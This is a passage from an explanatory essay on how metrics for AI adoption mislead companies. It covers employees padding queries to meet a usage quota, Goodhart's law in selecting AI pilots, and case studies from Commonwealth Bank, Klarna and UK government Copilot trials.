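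Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query, so they could see how employees met the quota. Of those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Ordinary work seems unlikely to produce this pattern. Employees also left much of their quota until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few working days accounted for 7% to 8%.

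Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The unrelated ones included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. The researchers counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already submitted that month, and used a language model to judge whether each query was related to work. The model's labels agreed closely with those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries.

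The share of padding could easily be higher than 31%. The test for repeats would miss an old query with one word changed, and the Microsoft engineer's questions about documented code would have counted as work-related. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but employees submitted most of them near the deadline, which suggests they had other reasons.

### What happened when the quota fell to 100

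After three months, branches reported that their staff found the quota of 200 queries a month time-consuming and difficult. Headquarters cut it to 100 in July without looking at what staff had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 adopted the new quota immediately, eight adopted it later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing the old one through December.

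Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues could compare employees on the lower quota in any month with employees of the same company who still had to submit 200 queries. They measured how much each person's behaviour changed after the switch, then subtracted the change over the same period in branches that had not switched. The two groups of branches had similar staff and AI use beforehand, and the researchers found no sign that the groups were already diverging.

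| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.69 fewer | 16.91 to 42.93 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 25.97 fewer | 18.99 to 33.07 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.72 fewer | 14.23 fewer to 7.48 more |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher | 1% to 14% higher |

Total use fell by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Staff also made 11.5 more of the most specific queries each month, such as a question about one product for one customer. A dashboard that counted only queries would have shown this as a 30% decline in AI adoption.

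Nearly all of the cut at MedTech Corp was padding. The simple model predicts instead that halving a quota would halve both useful use and padding, because an employee who meets the quota with the least effort splits it evenly between them. A likely reason for the difference is that employees have only so many questions worth asking. Someone with 70 of them would ask all 70 whether the quota is 200 or 100, and would add 130 pieces of padding to reach the higher quota but only 30 to reach the lower one.

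This explanation doesn't fit every employee. Those who had landed within 20 queries of the old quota in at least one month cut their use by about 59 queries a month, of which about 20 were useful, meaning work-related and not repeated. The remaining employees asked about 14 more useful queries and 13 fewer useless ones, so their total barely changed. The small average effect on useful queries combines a fall in one group with a rise in the other. It also depends somewhat on the statistical model. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend over time, the average fall in useful queries grew from 2.72 to 8.68 and was borderline statistically significant. The researchers could not see whether anyone used the answers, so the loss of about 20 useful queries in the first group may not have mattered much.

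The 7% rise in sales is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. MedTech Corp had individual output figures only for its salespeople, and the study covers just over 500 of them in eight branches. Eight branches are few for a comparison, although leaving out any one of them gave a similar estimate. Salespeople on the lower quota submitted about 30 fewer queries a month. If each query takes two minutes, that frees one hour a month, which seems far too little to raise sales that much.

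The researchers' own figures support the same conclusion. Each extra repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Salespeople submitted about 28 fewer of these under the lower quota, which would correspond to a 0.7% rise in sales, only a tenth of the estimated effect. Either most of the gain came from something else, or the true effect is close to the bottom of its range. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush to fill the quota may have crowded out regular sales work, but they cannot separate this from other explanations.

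The study cannot isolate the effect of the original quota, because every branch had to follow it from the same day and there was no comparison group. Some of the growth from 14.8% to 59.1% would probably have happened anyway, since the tool was only a month old. Still, 31% of employees first used the assistant in April, twice as many as in March, when it was voluntary and new to everyone. The quota probably caused a good part of that jump. The study does not show whether 100 was the right number, or whether the company would have done better with a quota of 50 or none, but it does suggest that a company can set a quota, watch how people meet it and then revise it.

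### The case for usage targets

Before the quota, most of MedTech Corp's staff had not opened a tool that could cut an hour of preparation to ten minutes. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboards sounded unhealthy, but he gave a good reason for some kind of incentive. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he told Roytburg, and most won't try something new without a push. The push need not be strong. When branches lowered the quota to 100, the number of people trying the assistant for the first time rose briefly, so the easier target apparently did not discourage newcomers.

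DORA, a Google research programme that studies how software teams perform, also sees a use for leaderboards at the start. About 30% of the developers it surveyed trusted AI output little or not at all. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) argues that a leaderboard can get such people to experiment at fairly low stakes, and can help a company find its heaviest users, some of whom may have worked out methods they could teach others.

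Conaway still concludes that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. One drawback undermines the teaching argument, because some developers have reportedly kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. Another is that people who fear for their jobs feel pressure to keep their numbers up, as the Microsoft engineer did. Conaway's examples of gaming come partly from Gergely's article, so they don't add much independent evidence that gaming is common. DORA suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case instead of comparing individuals.

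Shopify, which runs software for online shops, may have had the most success with a leaderboard. It built one in 2025, when coding tools were weaker and developers needed more persuading to try them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were using the tokens for, so anyone who padded their usage risked having to explain it to him. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage people from competing to top it. Gergely presents this as the example to follow. Even so, Osmonbekov reports that chief executive Tobi Lütke complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that make more work for colleagues.

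Some executives defend very heavy AI use. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. If so, a company that discouraged such spending would lose a great deal. But Bosworth was describing an exceptional engineer who presumably had good uses for the tokens, and an average engineer who used as many might not get similar results. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce the tokens, went further and offered a rule of thumb. "If your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong," he said, as quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

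By the summer, many companies had begun limiting employees' AI use instead. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month. Meta and AT&T also limit their employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A cap stops the worst waste, but it restrains an engineer like Bosworth's as much as someone running pointless agents overnight.

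The broadest evidence for targets comes from research outside AI. In a study published in 2007, the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked plant managers about 18 practices, including how they monitored performance, what targets they set and how they rewarded people. Companies with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable, and more of them stayed in business. This is a correlation, and successful companies may have more time and money for good management. The finding still counts against abandoning targets when employees game them.

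But Bloom and Van Reenen gave high scores only to companies whose targets balanced financial and other aims and connected each person's work to the goals of the whole company. A token quota would do badly by that standard. The best argument for such a quota is the much narrower one from MedTech Corp, that it can get people to try a tool they would otherwise ignore. That argument gets weaker the longer people have been using the tool.

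## How do metrics change which AI systems get scaled?

Even if nobody pads the numbers, managers who use them to choose between pilots can expect too much from the AI system they pick, or pick the wrong one.

### The pilot with the biggest number

Suppose a company's AI systems save each user two hours a week on average. The true savings vary between systems, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of one hour. The company can't observe the true savings, so it estimates them from short pilots. Chance factors, such as a busy month or an unusually keen team, add noise with a standard deviation of two hours. One pilot shows a saving of seven hours a week.

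If true savings and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the best guess is

expected true saving = average + reliability × (measured saving − average).

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured savings that comes from real differences between systems. Here it is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the company should expect the seven-hour pilot to save 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 hours. The same effect cut the drafting assistant's 10,000 reported hours to a best guess of 7,000, but it is stronger here because the pilots are noisier.

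The seven-hour pilot is still a better choice than an equally noisy pilot that shows five hours, for which the best guess is 2.6. But a committee can make a mistake if it uses the seven-hour figure for more than ranking. Suppose the licences and training are worth their price only if the system saves more than four hours a week. The chance that it truly does is about 13%, even though the pilot showed seven.

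Running more pilots widens the gap between the winner's measured and actual savings. Going from 20 such pilots to 100 raises the winner's measured savings from 6.2 hours to 7.6 on average, but its actual savings rise only from 2.8 hours to 3.1.

Even the ranking can be wrong if some pilots are noisier than others. Suppose another pilot shows only five hours but ran for longer with more people, which reduced the standard deviation of its noise to half an hour. Its reliability is 0.8 and the best guess for it is 4.4 hours, well above the best guess of three hours for the pilot at the top of the dashboard. Small pilots are more likely to come top or bottom because their results are noisier.

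Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and their simple model of it is the one above, a goal plus normal noise. They consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule, the source of the formula above, corrects for it. But to make the correction, the company has to know how noisy its pilots are. It can run some of them twice with different staff and estimate the reliability by correlating the two sets of results.

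### A cost that colleagues pay

Suppose the company measures time saved perfectly but counts only the time its AI users save. System A saves each user five hours a week, but colleagues spend four hours correcting what that user sends them. System B saves each user three hours, and colleagues spend half an hour on corrections.

| System | Saving on the dashboard | Cost to colleagues | Net saving |
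|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| B | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

A committee that ranks by the dashboard will pick A, although B saves two and a half times as much once colleagues' lost time is counted. A longer pilot won't fix this, because it will only confirm the measured savings of five and three hours. Nor will the correction for noise, which pulls both figures towards the average but leaves A ahead. The ranking is wrong whenever the difference in colleagues' lost time (here 3.5 hours) exceeds the difference in measured savings (here two). If both systems took four hours of colleagues' time, A would be the better choice, and B would take more time than it saved.

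This fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause: the goal depends on something that the metric leaves out. If the omitted factor behaves like ordinary noise, they treat the result as a worse case of regressional Goodhart. Otherwise it can become extremal Goodhart, in which choosing an extreme value of the metric leads to a region where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. This could happen with a writing tool. Colleagues can absorb a few extra drafts a week, and at that volume hours saved are a fair guide to value, but past some volume they can't keep up. A company whose earlier pilots all showed savings of between one and three hours would have good evidence that the metric works, and would then use it to choose a system that shows savings of five.

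The correction work that a system creates for colleagues is also easiest to miss during a pilot. If ten people use system A, their colleagues spend 40 hours a week on corrections, but those hours may be spread over several hundred people who don't know what is causing the extra work. By the time everyone has the system, and gains five hours a week but loses four to corrections, the company has already signed the contract.

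Manheim and Garrabrant describe two further variants. Causal Goodhart occurs when a manager's own action breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a company that makes its AI assistant open automatically at login will raise its count of active users without making the assistant more useful. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, such as the staff at MedTech Corp who padded their queries to avoid a fine. It can also affect pilots, since a vendor who knows that the committee ranks by hours saved can suggest running the trial in the department with the most meetings.

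### When stricter selection makes things worse

In the seven-hour example, picking the top pilot was still better than picking one at random. That result depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common.

Suppose a large group of companies collects results from 1,000 pilots whose true savings are spread evenly between zero and four hours. The measurements are exact, except that a logging fault adds 20 hours to the results of one pilot in 100, regardless of its true savings. If the group extends the 100 systems with the highest measured savings, it gets the ten with logging faults and the best 90 of the rest. The ten save two hours on average, and all 100 average about 3.6 hours. If the group extends only the top ten, all ten have logging faults and the average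 saving is two hours, the same as it would expect from choosing pilots at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a general version of this for a goal with an upper limit and errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. It falls no further if the errors are independent of the goal, but it can fall without limit if large errors are more common among the worst options.

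The paper also gives a rule of thumb for how selective to be when the goal has an upper limit. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, you should not be choosier than the top 49%, and even at 0.99 you should stop at the top 14%. A company that extends three pilots out of 30 is choosing the top 10%, which is stricter than either threshold. In another of the paper's examples, true value has a heavy tail as well, and the harm appears only when someone selects about one option in four million. Which case is closer to AI pilots depends on how the errors in hours saved are distributed, which a company would have to check in a sample of its own figures. Metrics that credit a fixed amount of time per action seem more likely than most to produce huge errors, because one heavy user can trigger the credit hundreds of times.

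The link between errors and true value may matter more to an ordinary company than the tails do. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the two are independent. For normal distributions, each extra hour on the dashboard then adds

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

hours of expected true saving, where *a* is the variance of true savings, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, which is negative if the worst systems are the most overstated. In the seven-hour example *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.

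| Correlation between error and true saving | *c* | True hours per extra measured hour | Best guess for the seven-hour pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3 hours |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 2 hours |
| −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 hours |

In the middle row, the dashboard contains no information about which system is better. In the last row, the company would do better to extend the systems at the bottom of the dashboard. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find a result they call benign, in which the metric becomes less informative at the top but the goal keeps rising. However, they assume that true values vary more than the errors do, and here the errors vary more. A negative correlation is plausible for AI tools. A system that writes careless drafts quickly earns a credit for every draft, but the carelessness makes its true saving small.

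Errors can also mislead without favouring bad systems on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about the reward scores used to train language models, gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only middling options have any error. The highest scores then go to middling options that happen to have large positive errors, because excellent options always receive accurate scores.

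### Managers who know about the cost and ignore it

The committee that picked system A did not know about the four hours of corrections. A manager who does know can still pick system A because of surrogation, which here means treating hours saved as the goal itself.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. They drew on the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead. A manager might ask "Does this raise the score?" in place of the harder question "Does this serve our strategy?" As the researchers predicted, managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less when it depended on several measures of the same aim.

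In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers examined what happens when managers help set strategy. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it without making the choice did not reduce surrogation. Consulting department heads about AI and then deciding centrally may therefore do little to protect a company from surrogation.

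Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested the separate effects of pay and company culture. Eighty people recruited online acted as managers in a short business case. Some received fixed pay and others received performance pay, with up to $9 at stake, and the case described a culture that valued either control or flexibility. Performance pay led to significantly more surrogation, while culture made no significant difference. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

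Akinyele reads the 2013 result as a reason to involve managers in choosing the measures, but the experiment was about choosing the strategy. A department head who picks "hours saved" from a vendor's menu may not have thought about what the measure is for.

People may mistake measures for goals because measures are easier to grasp than strategies. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared brain activity while people processed phrases about each. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for the measures. This fits the idea that measures are easier to grasp, but a brain scan cannot show that the difference leads to worse decisions.

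The experiments did not involve AI, and a person playing a manager for a few dollars has less to lose than one with a real budget, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They also suggest a limit to the advice to use several measures. A dashboard might show hours saved, the dollar value of those hours and the number of tasks automated, but none of these includes the time colleagues spend on corrections. A manager whose pay depends on all three therefore has no more reason to choose system B than one whose pay depends on hours saved alone.

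### Does automation go first to what firms can measure?

A committee can only rank pilots that have been measured. If some kinds of work are easier to count, systems for that work may get funded even when others would have been more valuable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly that the old dividing line in automation, between routine and non-routine work, is giving way to one between work people can measure and work they can't. "Any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized," they write, however prestigious or complex it used to be.

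Their model gives each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost for a person to verify the result is

wage × time until an error shows ÷ experience.

A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It is affordable to verify if verification costs less than a fixed budget. These two tests sort tasks into four zones.

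| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate, but checking the results still takes experienced people, whose number grows slowly. Competition then pushes firms to deploy systems in the runaway risk zone, where the output looks good on whatever metric the firm has but is too expensive for anyone to check properly.

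Catalini and colleagues' model isn't evidence that automation goes first to measurable work, because that claim is part of its definitions. They define the share of tasks that agents can "measure" as the share for which automation costs less than the wage, so measurable tasks are by definition the ones worth automating. A fuller version ties the cost of automation to how many hard-to-measure details a task involves. That claim is more substantive, but the paper offers no data to test it.

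The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The core model ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and takes the wage and the checking budget as given. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that experts may become more expensive as demand for checking grows, and that insurance or liability rules could change the budget. The formula for checking is harder to accept. Under it, if an error in a contract takes two years to show and an error in a delivery takes a week, the contract costs about 100 times as much to verify, even if a lawyer could spot the error in ten minutes. They reply that the firm remains liable until the error shows, and that experience shortens the wait. This is reasonable for a bet on a new business, where nobody can know the outcome early, but much less so for a contract.

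Several studies bear indirectly on the measurability argument. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), researchers asked firms how likely they would be to use AI for a set of extra tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the tasks as more or less complex. The paper's subtitle is "How Task Complexity Reduces Automation Risk". That effect would fit the measurability argument if complex tasks are harder to measure, but they may also just be harder for AI to do. The firms were also only stating intentions, which didn't commit them to anything.

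Adoption data give the argument less support. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used configuration files on GitHub to find workers who had built AI agents into their workflows, and concluded that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 task descriptions by how much they involve carrying out work rather than judging it. Occupations heavy in execution shrank faster between 2022 and 2025 in sectors that used more AI, but the pattern disappeared when the study weighted AI use by employment. The study also couldn't separate AI from other software. Execution is not quite the same as measurable work, but if AI were already taking over all the work that firms can count, the pattern should have been clearer.

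Some explanations of what firms automate don't depend on how measurable the work is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the case for automating a step depends on the steps around it. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final output, so a step between two automated ones is cheap to automate too. Consistent with this, the paper finds that AI is more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) instead explains automation by the cost of accuracy. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm stops when the extra labour saved would no longer cover the expense, which often means automating only part of a task. A firm that followed either rule would scale some systems and drop others in ways that could look, from outside, like chasing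 metrics.

### Budgets and easy attribution

The best-known claim that metrics steer AI budgets comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a research project on AI agents. The report, famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, also said that sales and marketing received the largest share of AI budgets, although back-office projects often brought better returns. Its explanation was that sales teams can point to figures boards already follow, such as the number of product demonstrations booked or the speed of email replies, while savings in procurement or legal work are harder to trace to a tool.

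The explanation is plausible, but the method can't establish it. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of about 300 public AI projects. Its budget shares come from asking executives how they would divide an imaginary $100, not from records of what their companies spent. People who attend conferences and agree to interviews may also differ from other executives. Sales and marketing would attract money for other reasons too, since language models are good at writing emails and many executives care more about growth than about cheaper invoicing. A test of whether attribution matters would have to compare projects with similar expected value whose results are easier or harder to measure. MIT NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some interest in the conclusion that companies were buying the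 wrong kind of AI.

### Containment rates and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Call centres are a good place to look for decisions based on metrics, because they have measured their work in detail for decades. Their main AI metric is the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that an automated system ends without passing them to a person. *Goodhart's Law Is Eating Your Voice AI Rollout*, a Smart Customer Service column by the voice-AI engineer Amber Sahdev, explains that the rate is appealing because it is available immediately, moves quickly and makes a clean headline. But it also rises if the system blocks a transfer to a person, keeps taking the customer through the same steps or confidently does the wrong thing.

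Repeat calls can make this worse. If a customer calls three times about one refund, and the bot ends the first two calls without solving anything before a person takes the third, the bot has contained two of the three contacts, a containment rate of 67%. If it had passed the first call to a person, the rate would have been zero. Sahdev suggests counting a contact as a success only if the customer's problem is resolved, they don't call back within a set number of days and the bot made no serious error. The column draws on conversations with hundreds of vendors, buyers and operators, but gives no figures for how often a high containment rate hides poor service.

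In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, a decision linked to a voice bot that sorted incoming calls. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the bank credited the bot with reducing call volumes by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were increasing. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank refused to be open about call volumes, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

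In August the bank reversed the job cuts. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's statement that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reported that the bank also conceded it had underestimated how many staff it needed. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

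The bank's figure and the staff's experience could both be accurate. If weekly calls would have grown from 50,000 to 55,000 without the bot, and the bot removed 2,000, staff would still have 3,000 more to handle than before. The bank's mistake would then have been to assume that it needed fewer people because the bot had avoided some calls.

The 2,000 calls a week also seem too few to explain 45 job cuts, since they come to about nine calls a day for each worker. If each worker took 30 calls a day, about 13 people could handle 2,000 calls in a five-day week. Perhaps the bot shortened other calls as well, or the remaining calls were long. But the bank may also have wanted to cut costs anyway and used the bot's results as a reason.

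At the time, a spokesman for the bank told Cyber Daily that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on complex ones that "need empathy and experience". The union suspected cost-cutting and pointed to work that the bank was moving to India. Information Age reported that the bank had been hiring more than 100 software engineers there after dismissing hundreds of Australian workers. Those were different jobs from the 45, so the hiring is better evidence of the bank's general interest in cheaper labour than of its reasons for the call centre cuts. In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, despite profits in the billions, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

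In this case, a bank defended a scaling decision with a metric that did not support it. Public information doesn't show what managers would have done if the bot had removed only 200 calls, so it is unclear whether the metric caused the decision. Because the bank justified the cuts by lower call volumes, staff who could see the queues had a specific claim to dispute, which helped them more than if the bank had said only that it wanted to spend less.

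The bank reversed its decision on the jobs but not on the technology. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes a three-week review of the roles and does not suggest that the bank would withdraw the bot. By July 2026, the bank was planning to extend another AI agent, which connects customers to the right kind of support, beyond its retail business (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*).

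### Klarna's return to human staff

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when judging its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Information Age lists Klarna among several companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI, but Klarna continued to use the assistant for a large share of its chats.

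Siemiatkowski's remark is better evidence than anything in the Commonwealth Bank case that the way a company evaluated an AI system shaped how far the company took it, because the remark comes from the person in charge. But he blamed cost, and a company may want lower costs for their own sake. Klarna could have known that service would get worse, accepted that to save money, and later changed its mind. Whether or not that was a bad decision, it would not have resulted from a misleading metric.

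Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it listed in New York in September 2025. A company about to list gains from looking like a leader in AI, and "the work of 700 staff" is an easy figure to repeat to investors. The number may have mattered more as publicity than as a guide for managers.

Besides reporting how much the assistant handled, Klarna said in the same 2024 announcement that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. Critics of containment rates recommend measures like these. If Siemiatkowski was right about quality, these measures did not reveal the problem in the first month, when Klarna was publicly saying that the assistant worked.

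## Do reported hours saved show up in firms' output?

A company can pick the right AI system, correctly count the hours it saves and still produce no more than before. An hour saved adds output only if the saving is real, the employee spends the time on useful work, and no slower stage holds that work up.

### From a saved hour to more output

In a British government trial in late 2024, civil servants reported that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, or 5.9% of a 7.4-hour day. If they put half of that time into useful work, their output can rise by about 2.9%. The rise will be smaller if they forgot to subtract the time they spent checking what Copilot wrote from the savings they reported.

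Time saved on one step can go into useful work and still not raise a firm's output, if a later step is already at capacity. Suppose a team drafts 20 reports a week, and the one lawyer who has to approve them can manage 20. The drafters become 5.9% faster and spend all the time they save on more drafts, so they now write just over 21 a week. The lawyer still approves 20. After a year about 60 drafts are waiting and the company has published no extra reports, even though the drafters did save the hours they reported. The company would have done better to speed up the approvals.

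In *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues report that 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A longer backlog can help a laboratory by giving it more hypotheses from which to choose the most promising. But the laboratory will run more experiments only if it has the people and equipment.

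Losses at each step multiply. Suppose four-fifths of the reported 5.9% time saving is real, staff put half of that into useful work, and a quarter of the useful work is held up before it adds to output. Output then rises by about 1.8% among the people who use the tool. If they make up a fifth of the staff, the company's output rises by about 0.35%. Users could honestly report saving nearly half an hour a day while managers saw no effect in the accounts.

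Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, build a similar discount into an existing economic model. They multiply what AI could contribute by a number between zero and one for how well a firm's structure and incentives suit the tool. They don't estimate that number, so the model shows how gains can disappear but not how often they do.

### Two evaluations of Copilot

The figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes from the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report on its three-month trial with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The service averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top answer as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third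 said they saved over half an hour.

The trial had no comparison group, and the average is based only on people's own estimates. The respondents also seem to have been keener than most licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that 20% saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the respondents, the average would be about 21 minutes. Over 70% of users agreed that Copilot gave them more time for strategic work, but the Government Digital Service said it could not identify how they spent the time they saved.

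The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, collected more detail about its own 1,000 licences for *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 tasks.

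In the diaries, people also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, the department counted all the time spent on the task as a loss.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
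| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Brainstorming had the largest reported saving, but three-quarters of it disappeared after the adjustment. Image generation went from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour, because staff didn't use many of the images or made them only because they had Copilot. The adjustment may be too harsh, since it treats every extra task as worthless. For example, a meeting summary may be well worth reading for someone who missed the meeting.

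Weighting the adjusted figures by number of tasks gives a saving of about two hours a week for each diary, or roughly 24 minutes a day. The two evaluations found roughly similar time savings, although the department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments, and its diary keepers were also self-selected.

The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity. The department interviewed six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the people who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department gathered little data on it and none from before the pilot, so it could easily have missed a modest rise in output.

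The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
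| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these results. The slide still shows how a time saving can mislead, because a count of hours saved would include nearly eight minutes for a slide that somebody then had to correct. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which people believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Both evaluations tested the Copilot of late 2024, and newer versions may handle slides and spreadsheets much better.

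### How the government and the press used the results

Ministers presented an average saving of 26 minutes to Parliament in June 2025 in a written statement, *AI in Government*. They described a "robust methodology" and said that AI tools were "liberating civil servants from repetitive administrative tasks". They mentioned the 17% who saw no clear saving, but not that the average came from people's own estimates or that nobody had identified how staff used the time saved. The government planned to act on the findings through a new AI adoption unit. It also wanted to give an AI tool to the groups with the highest and lowest savings and track the benefits.

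Trade journalists linked the result to the government's goal of £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector. Horton (2025), in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, mentioned the goal and noted that AI was at the centre of the government's plans. Chambers, in *Microsoft AI saves UK civil servants two weeks of work per year*, went further and wrote that a "major productivity boost" was paving the way for the savings. Microsoft hosts a copy of the Government Digital Service report on its UK press site.

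The trade department announced its result with less fanfare. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) listed the tasks that Copilot sped up and those it didn't, and reported that 72% of respondents were satisfied, but left out the finding on productivity. A manager who read only the publicity would have thought that one trial had shown higher productivity and the other had shown satisfied users, although neither had measured output.

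### What executives see in their own firms

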